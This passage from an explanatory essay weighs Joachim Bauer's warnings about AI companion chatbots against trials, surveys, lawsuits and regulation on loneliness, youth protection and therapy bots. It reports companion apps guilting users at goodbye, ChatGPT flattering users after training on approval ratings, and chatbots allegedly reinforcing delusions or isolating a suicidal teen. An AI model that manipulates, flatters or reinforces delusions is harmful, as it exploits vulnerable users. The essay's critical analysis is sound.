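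Bauer's argument from origins doesn't answer this. Flight also developed in living beings, but aeroplanes fly without being alive. He would have to show that feeling consists in keeping a living body alive, so that hunger, fear and tiredness are what it is like for an organism to look after itself. Some neuroscientists think so. On this view, a chatbot can't feel because it has no blood sugar to keep up and no death to avoid. His parallel claim about intelligence is harder to defend, since Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of a program that has no body.

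Functionalism doesn't imply that today's chatbots are conscious either, because a language model is organized quite differently from the complete copy of a brain that Chalmers's patient has. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. They judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Asking a chatbot whether it is conscious doesn't help, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to employ a researcher who looks for signs of consciousness in its models, according to heise online's *Missing Link*. Bauer may well be right about the companions now on sale, but he is much more certain than anyone can be at present.

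Most of the harm he describes doesn't depend on whether chatbots have feelings. If a teenager stops seeing her friends because she talks to a chatbot every night, her loss is the same whether or not the chatbot enjoys the conversation. If it did have feelings, there would be a further problem, because a company would be renting out a being that can suffer and letting customers choose its character.

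Bauer's own account of resonance doesn't explain why resonance from a chatbot should nourish people less than resonance from a person. In his account, the receiver responds to a voice, a look or a sentence, and a good enough imitation will do, which is why actors can make an audience cry. He even says that paintings trigger resonance. The best candidate for an explanation is that an AI companion needs nothing. Its user never has to comfort it while tired, wait for it or forgive it, and so gets no practice in the giving that friendship requires. The same would be true of a conscious companion trained never to ask for anything.

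### Who profits from attachment?

Bauer writes in 2026 that "technology giants in Silicon Valley that offer chatbots are businesspeople and not charities." He says they want to keep customers by any means, and build and program their chatbots accordingly.

He has good evidence for his objection to companion apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of six major apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. The bots made users feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or wrote as if physically restraining them. In experiments, De Freitas and colleagues also found that such farewells kept people in the conversation longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The sixth app didn't use these tactics, so a company can sell a companion app without them.

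The motive is less simple for general assistants such as ChatGPT. A subscriber on a flat monthly rate who chats all night uses more computing power but brings in no extra money. The company wants the customer to renew, which a useful assistant can achieve without romance. Attachment can also arise without anyone planning it. People like being agreed with, so training a model on their approval makes it agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings.

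### What trials and surveys found

The largest experiment so far comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and so has an interest in the result. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

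At the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Neither change is strong evidence of a chatbot's effect, because there was no group without a chatbot, and the season or the holidays could have caused both. People who talked to ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they had started. This fits Bauer's view, but participants chose how long they talked, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more for that reason.

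The randomized part of the trial supports Bauer less well. He puts great weight on the warm, empathic voice, but at equal amounts of use, people with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than people who typed. The advantages of voice disappeared with heavier use. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, and most had never used a companion app, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with one.

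Other experiments have found a benefit. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, report that a short conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as one with another person. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that this was partly because users felt heard. In Bauer's terms, simulated resonance can relieve loneliness, at least during the session. However, the other person in such an experiment is a stranger, and few people would consider messages from a stranger comparable to a friend's company.

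The benefit shrinks over longer periods. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days, and found no significant difference overall between the two groups' social lives. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) had first-year students text every day for two weeks with either a randomly chosen fellow student or a very supportive chatbot, while others wrote a short diary entry. The best experimental support for Bauer is their finding that texting the fellow student reduced loneliness, while the chatbot did no better than the diary.

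The study closest to Bauer's theory is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of the 331 who still used the platform and described their relationship with it, 173 had described it as some form of companionship in the first survey and 217 did in the second. The study also found the displacement Bauer warns about. People who used the platform more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others were worse off.

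The links were weak, though. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same second survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbot. How much people had used it a year earlier was not directly linked to their later well-being. Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using it altogether, which one wouldn't expect if nobody could stop.

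Surveys of young people can't separate cause from effect either. In November 2026, 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show which of them were lonely before they started using it. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so for most of them a companion has not replaced everybody else, though Bauer's fear is realistic for a minority.

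### Suicide, murder and the lawsuits

In the 2026 book, Bauer warns that using chatbots can lead to severe emotional dependence and to mental disorders "up to murder and suicide". His warning is based on real deaths, but the chatbots' role in them is mostly alleged.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI character. His mother sued the company and Google, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

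In the murder case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT agreed with his paranoid beliefs. His mother's estate alleges that the chatbot worsened his delusions about her. Soelberg had a history of mental illness, and we can't know what he would have done without the chatbot. But psychiatrists advise against reinforcing delusions, and a chatbot trained to please its users can easily reinforce them.

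By October 2026, OpenAI faced more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI points to what it calls industry-leading protections for different age groups.

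According to a 2026 article in the journal of BzKJ, the German federal agency that protects young people in the media, chatbots respond consistently when someone plainly announces a crisis but may give unsuitable answers when the signs are indirect or ambiguous. This weakness would explain some of the cases above, because desperate fourteen-year-olds don't always say plainly that they are in crisis.

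None of this shows how often dependence on a chatbot ends in suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in danger without ChatGPT, and some may have found help through it. To know whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use them. Bauer is right that dependence can end in suicide, but the evidence doesn't show that it usually does.

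### Chatbots as therapists

Bauer says chatbots now fill roles including friend, lover and psychotherapist, and he accuses Silicon Valley of wanting to replace doctors and nurses with chatbots and robots. As a practising psychotherapist, he has a professional stake in the question, but also decades of experience with it. If resonance from another person keeps people healthy, treatment without another person should lack the essential ingredient.

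The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn raised the same doubt in an interview with bvvp (2024), a German psychotherapists' association. She asked whether it is enough for patients to project feelings onto something that has none, or whether they need a person to recognize them and their suffering. Here, unlike with most of the harm from companions, it could matter that the machine feels nothing. A trial can test whether patients get better.

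For some time there was little evidence. Commenting on a study of ChatGPT's answers in couples therapy, the psychologist Lasse Sander said there was no robust evidence on whether psychotherapy with AI works. He objected that the study had not measured whether anyone's symptoms improved.

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College measured this in 2025 with Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list. In the Therabot group, symptoms of depression fell by 51 percent on average and symptoms of anxiety by 31 percent, clearly more than in the waiting-list group. Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate their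 bond with a human therapist.

A waiting list is a weak comparison because the people on it know they are getting no treatment, and the trial can't show whether Therabot is as good as a therapist. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in when something looked dangerous, which nobody does for a person confiding in an ordinary chatbot. Approved AI products are still rare. According to 2026 slides by the Psychotherapeutenkammer Berlin, the city's professional body for psychotherapists, Germany has 30 approved health apps for psychotherapy, two of which use AI.

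The result is still a problem for Bauer's argument. The patients bonded with Therabot even though they knew it was software, as he says people do, and they got better. The bond, which he regards as the danger, may have helped them improve.

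## What rules and habits does he ask for?

In his 2026 book, Bauer writes that private users, above all children and teenagers, are in a lawless space on social media, in video games and with chatbots, and that youth protection in effect no longer applies there. In 2023 he cited a survey by the health insurer DAK and Hamburg's university hospital, as quoted in a review of *Realitätsverlust* by the Swiss site Schweizer Standpunkt (republished by Nouveau Monde's *Médias numériques*). The survey found that 74 percent of 10- to 17-year-olds in Germany used social media daily, and that 40 percent spent at least three hours a day on them during the week. More than 23 percent, about 1.2 million, showed risky or pathological use. Bauer thinks the true figures are probably higher.

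In a later round, which DAK published in March 2025, that share was almost 26 percent, or about 1.3 million. But the most serious group had shrunk from 6.7 percent in 2022 to 4.7 percent. In 2019 the combined share was about 11 percent, so most of the rise came in the pandemic years, when schools and sports clubs closed for months.

In the passage the review quotes, Bauer seems to infer the 23 percent from the number of young people who spend more than four hours a day on social media, but the researchers measure risky and pathological use by asking whether young people have lost control and neglect other things. Bauer also says these users meet the World Health Organization's criteria, but the organization recognizes only a gaming disorder, and the researchers adapted the gaming criteria to social media.

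### A traffic code for the digital world

Bauer uses road traffic to explain which rules he thinks are missing online. If the roads were like the digital world, he writes in 2026, there would be no traffic code, no speed limits, no minimum age for a driving licence, no approval of vehicles and no liability for accidents.

This reads like a list of demands, but he doesn't say there how old someone should be to use a chatbot, who should approve it or what a speed limit for conversations would look like. He also doesn't say what the law should forbid companies to do. In the 2025 keynote, Bauer said that digital products can be good if people control them and not the other way round, which is advice to users, not a proposal for a law.

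Bauer isn't asking for a ban on digital products. He compares them to cars, and calls both wonderful tools when people use them sensibly and sparingly. He regrets that planners spent decades paving cities for cars before they understood that cities have to suit people, and he doesn't want to repeat that mistake with digital products.

The history of road traffic supports him. More than 21,000 people died on the roads of the two German states in 1970, and fewer than 3,000 a year die on German roads now, although there are far more cars. Speed limits, alcohol limits, seat belts, safer cars and better emergency care all helped. But nobody can count the friendships that a teenager didn't form because of a chatbot, so that harm is harder to measure than road deaths.

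### Is it really lawless?

The law does apply to children online. German law requires providers to keep children away from content that could harm their development, and to restrict pornography to adults. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors and bans advertising based on profiling them. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 it has also required chatbots to make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious.

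In February 2023, before *Realitätsverlust* appeared, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app didn't check ages. It later fined the company five million euros.

Bauer's claim is better supported if he means that the rules have little effect. GMK (2026), a German association for media education, writes that the law increasingly covers AI systems aimed at children but that enforcement is still inadequate. Social media companies have long set a minimum age of 13 in their own terms, but a nine-year-old could get in by entering a false year of birth. *Soziale Medien Verbote und Altersgrenzen für Jugendliche* (2025), the transcript of a Science Media Center expert briefing, describes many children under 13 on the platforms and no working system for checking ages.

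He is also largely right that nobody has to approve these products before they go on sale. Koch points out in *Intimate with Machines* that a new drug goes through about ten years of tests, while publishing an app requires only a developer account, which costs 99 dollars a year at Apple. The AI Act requires checks on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants, but companion apps aren't normally in that class.

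EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that cover software and medically recognized psychological harm. Families will still have to show that a defect in a chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when a child was already unwell.

California has had a law on companion chatbots in force since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from users they know are minors. They must also remind these minors at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. In Bauer's terms, the law contains a traffic code and accident liability, but no approval test or minimum age.

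### What follows if reminders don't work

If Bauer is right that reminders don't loosen the bond, part of this legislation will fail. A duty to disclose could still prevent deception, for example when a bot poses as a woman on a dating site, but it wouldn't help a teenager who has known for months that she is talking to a chatbot. In California's three-hour message, the advice to take a break would matter more than the reminder that the chatbot isn't human.

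Education about AI has the same problem. BzKJ's *Kinder und Jugendliche im Gespräch mit KI* (2026), an article from the German youth protection agency's journal, recommends teaching children how AI works so that they keep a healthy distance from chatbots. It explains that chatbots seem understanding but usually just confirm what the user thinks, possibly even when the user talks about revenge or self-harm. A child can know this and still feel understood by a chatbot, so the lesson may be more useful if it also teaches children to take serious problems to a person.

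If information isn't enough, lawmakers have to change the product or keep children away from it. In LMU's *Social Media* (2026), a set of statements from researchers at the University of Munich, the psychologist Sarah Diefenbach describes features a law could address, such as feeds with no natural end and autoplay that starts the next video by itself. Companion apps have an equivalent in the guilt-inducing farewell, which a law could forbid without banning the apps.

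China's internet regulator went further in December 2025, when it proposed rules for humanlike chatbots. Providers would have to step in when users become dependent, and could not design chatbots to replace social contact. These rules are very close to Bauer's concern, but they would also require companies to monitor users' emotional states, which would give them even more of the intimate data he doesn't want them to have.

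Lawmakers would also need to know which features cause harm, and Bauer's theory could mislead them. It suggests that a warm voice is especially dangerous, but the four-week ChatGPT trial did not support this, so a ban on such voices might have achieved nothing.

The evidence on time limits is discouraging too. China restricted minors' gaming hours in 2019, but David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed a huge set of playing records and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data covered players of all ages, so the restriction may still have worked for some children.

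### The argument about a minimum age

Germany has debated a minimum age for social media for much of 2026. In June the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, opposed a blanket ban. Simon (2026) presents the council's statement in *Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt*, a set of slides for a conference at Hamburg's university hospital. The statement emphasizes children's participation and skills as well as their protection. Bergt (2026) agrees with the council in *Mindestalter für Social Media* and calls a ban the path of least resistance.

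An expert commission appointed by the family minister, Karin Prien, presented 56 recommendations on 24 June. Klöpper (2026), in *Expertenkommission zu Social Media*, reported that the age limit was still undecided and that a ban up to 13 and a risk-based assessment of each provider were under discussion. Prien favoured 13. The commission presented its final report on 11 September, according to Deutscher Bildungsserver's *Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt* (2026). Bauer's driving-licence comparison puts him closer to the supporters of an age limit, but he doesn't name an age when he makes it.

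Australia has required social media platforms to keep out under-16s since December 2025, and by January they had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. In *Vom australischen Social Media Verbot zum EU KIDS Act*, a podcast from the Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg, the legal scholar Stephan Dreyer says that teenagers are still on the same platforms, although critics had predicted they would move to unregulated services. He says parents now know less about what their children do there, because they assume that the state has taken care of it.

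If Dreyer is right, the ban has so far weakened one of the protections Bauer cares about most, parents' attention. But Dreyer's description covers less than a year. A limit might also work better for children who haven't yet opened an account than for fifteen-year-olds who lost theirs, and it will take years to find out.

Other objections would hold even if the ban worked perfectly. Many young Australians got their news mainly from social media, and Dreyer says they haven't yet switched to other sources. GMK points to the UN children's rights committee, which holds that children have a right to take part in digital life and to privacy, as well as to protection. Checking children's ages also means checking everyone else's, and Dreyer sees unresolved questions about this in the EU KIDS Act, a draft European law that combines new age limits with design rules.

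These objections are weaker for companion apps, because a thirteen-year-old who can't use one doesn't lose her class chat or the news. A company can also set an age limit itself, as Character.AI did in November 2025 when it stopped open-ended conversations for under-18s. Australia's age limit wasn't written for companion apps, but *Experts alarmed over chatbot harm to teens*, from the Australian Psychological Society, reports that some experts want to extend the legislation to them.

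General assistants are harder to deal with, because a child can use the same chatbot for help with fractions and as a confidant. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have banned companion chatbots for minors if harm was foreseeable. He feared it would amount to a total ban on such tools for young people.

An age limit also doesn't give a lonely child anyone else to talk to. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mein Freund, der Chatbot* (2026) notes that chatbots appeal as advisers and substitute friends especially when the people around a child offer little support.

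### Phones, parents and people who are present

Bauer's advice for everyday life is clearer than his ideas on regulation. In the 2026 book he says that people who constantly have to react to digital stimuli have no time for themselves and can't really meet anyone else. He complains that parents, in good faith, gave their children devices and game consoles far too early and mostly have no idea what their children see on them. He evidently wants parents to wait longer and to check what their children are seeing, though again he gives no age.

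He includes himself in the criticism. While he was writing the book at his daughter's country house, his almost four-year-old granddaughter objected that he kept sitting at his laptop when he could have played with her. She handed him a scribbled piece of paper and said it was a ticket for writing too much on the computer. Bauer says she was right.

Research also supports her. Sarah Myruski and colleagues (2018) asked mothers to play with their babies and then look at a phone without responding to them. The babies became more distressed and explored less while their mothers were on the phone. The study shows an immediate reaction, not lasting damage, and larger studies of parents' device use have found only weak links with children's development. But putting the phone away at dinner has no real downside, so the evidence for doing it doesn't have to be very strong.

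It is less clear that contact has to be physical. In *Pro und Kontra*, von Gottberg cites the 2024 JIM survey, in which 38 percent of young people said it made no difference whether they communicated with friends digitally or in person. Bauer could take this as a symptom of the loss of reality. It could also mean that a message from a good friend provides much of what the friendship offers, in which case parents should worry more about chatbots than about class chats.

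For the 2026 lecture, Evangelische Akademie Bad Boll described a choice between using technology as a tool and people becoming tools of digital systems. Most people would choose the first, but it is hard to tell which one applies. One test might be whether someone opened the app for a purpose and closed it once that was done.

### Nurseries and schools

Bauer says Silicon Valley wants to replace nursery staff and teachers with chatbots and robots, but he wants children to learn from people. The Schweizer Standpunkt review criticizes routinely giving tablets even to nursery children. It also reports that, in Bauer's experience, authorities issue recommendations that contradict what practitioners have learned.

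Medical advice supports his position on nurseries. German medical societies advise parents to keep children under three away from screens altogether and to allow three- to six-year-olds at most half an hour, and only on some days. Sweden's government decided in 2023 to drop plans to make digital devices compulsory in preschools.

The disagreement is greater over schools. Ringendahl (2026), in *Dolchstoß fürs Denken*, reports that Norway, long a digital pioneer, is removing AI from its schools, while Germany is bringing chatbots that protect pupils' data into lessons. The German authorities argue that pupils will use AI anyway and should learn to do so with a teacher. According to CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems*, the European Commission's special panel on child safety online similarly wants to help children learn to use these technologies and not rely on access restrictions alone.

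Bauer's road comparison supports the authorities, because a driving licence requires lessons as well as a minimum age. The two sides are also closer than they sound on when children should start. The scientific commission whose optimism Spitzer criticizes advised primary schools to concentrate on reading and writing without language models, and secondary schools to introduce them gradually from about Year 8. A school could follow that advice and still have pupils write their essays themselves, as Bauer wants.

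Either approach needs adults with time and training. Reuter (2026), in *Eltern und Mitschüler sollen es richten*, reports that Germany's education ministers call media literacy important but have adopted no concrete measures. The expert commission wants every school to have at least one contact person trained in media education. Local authorities liked the commission's ideas but asked who would pay for them. Meineck (2026), in *Warten aufs Sofortprogramm*, reports that in July the family ministry did not yet want to talk about money.
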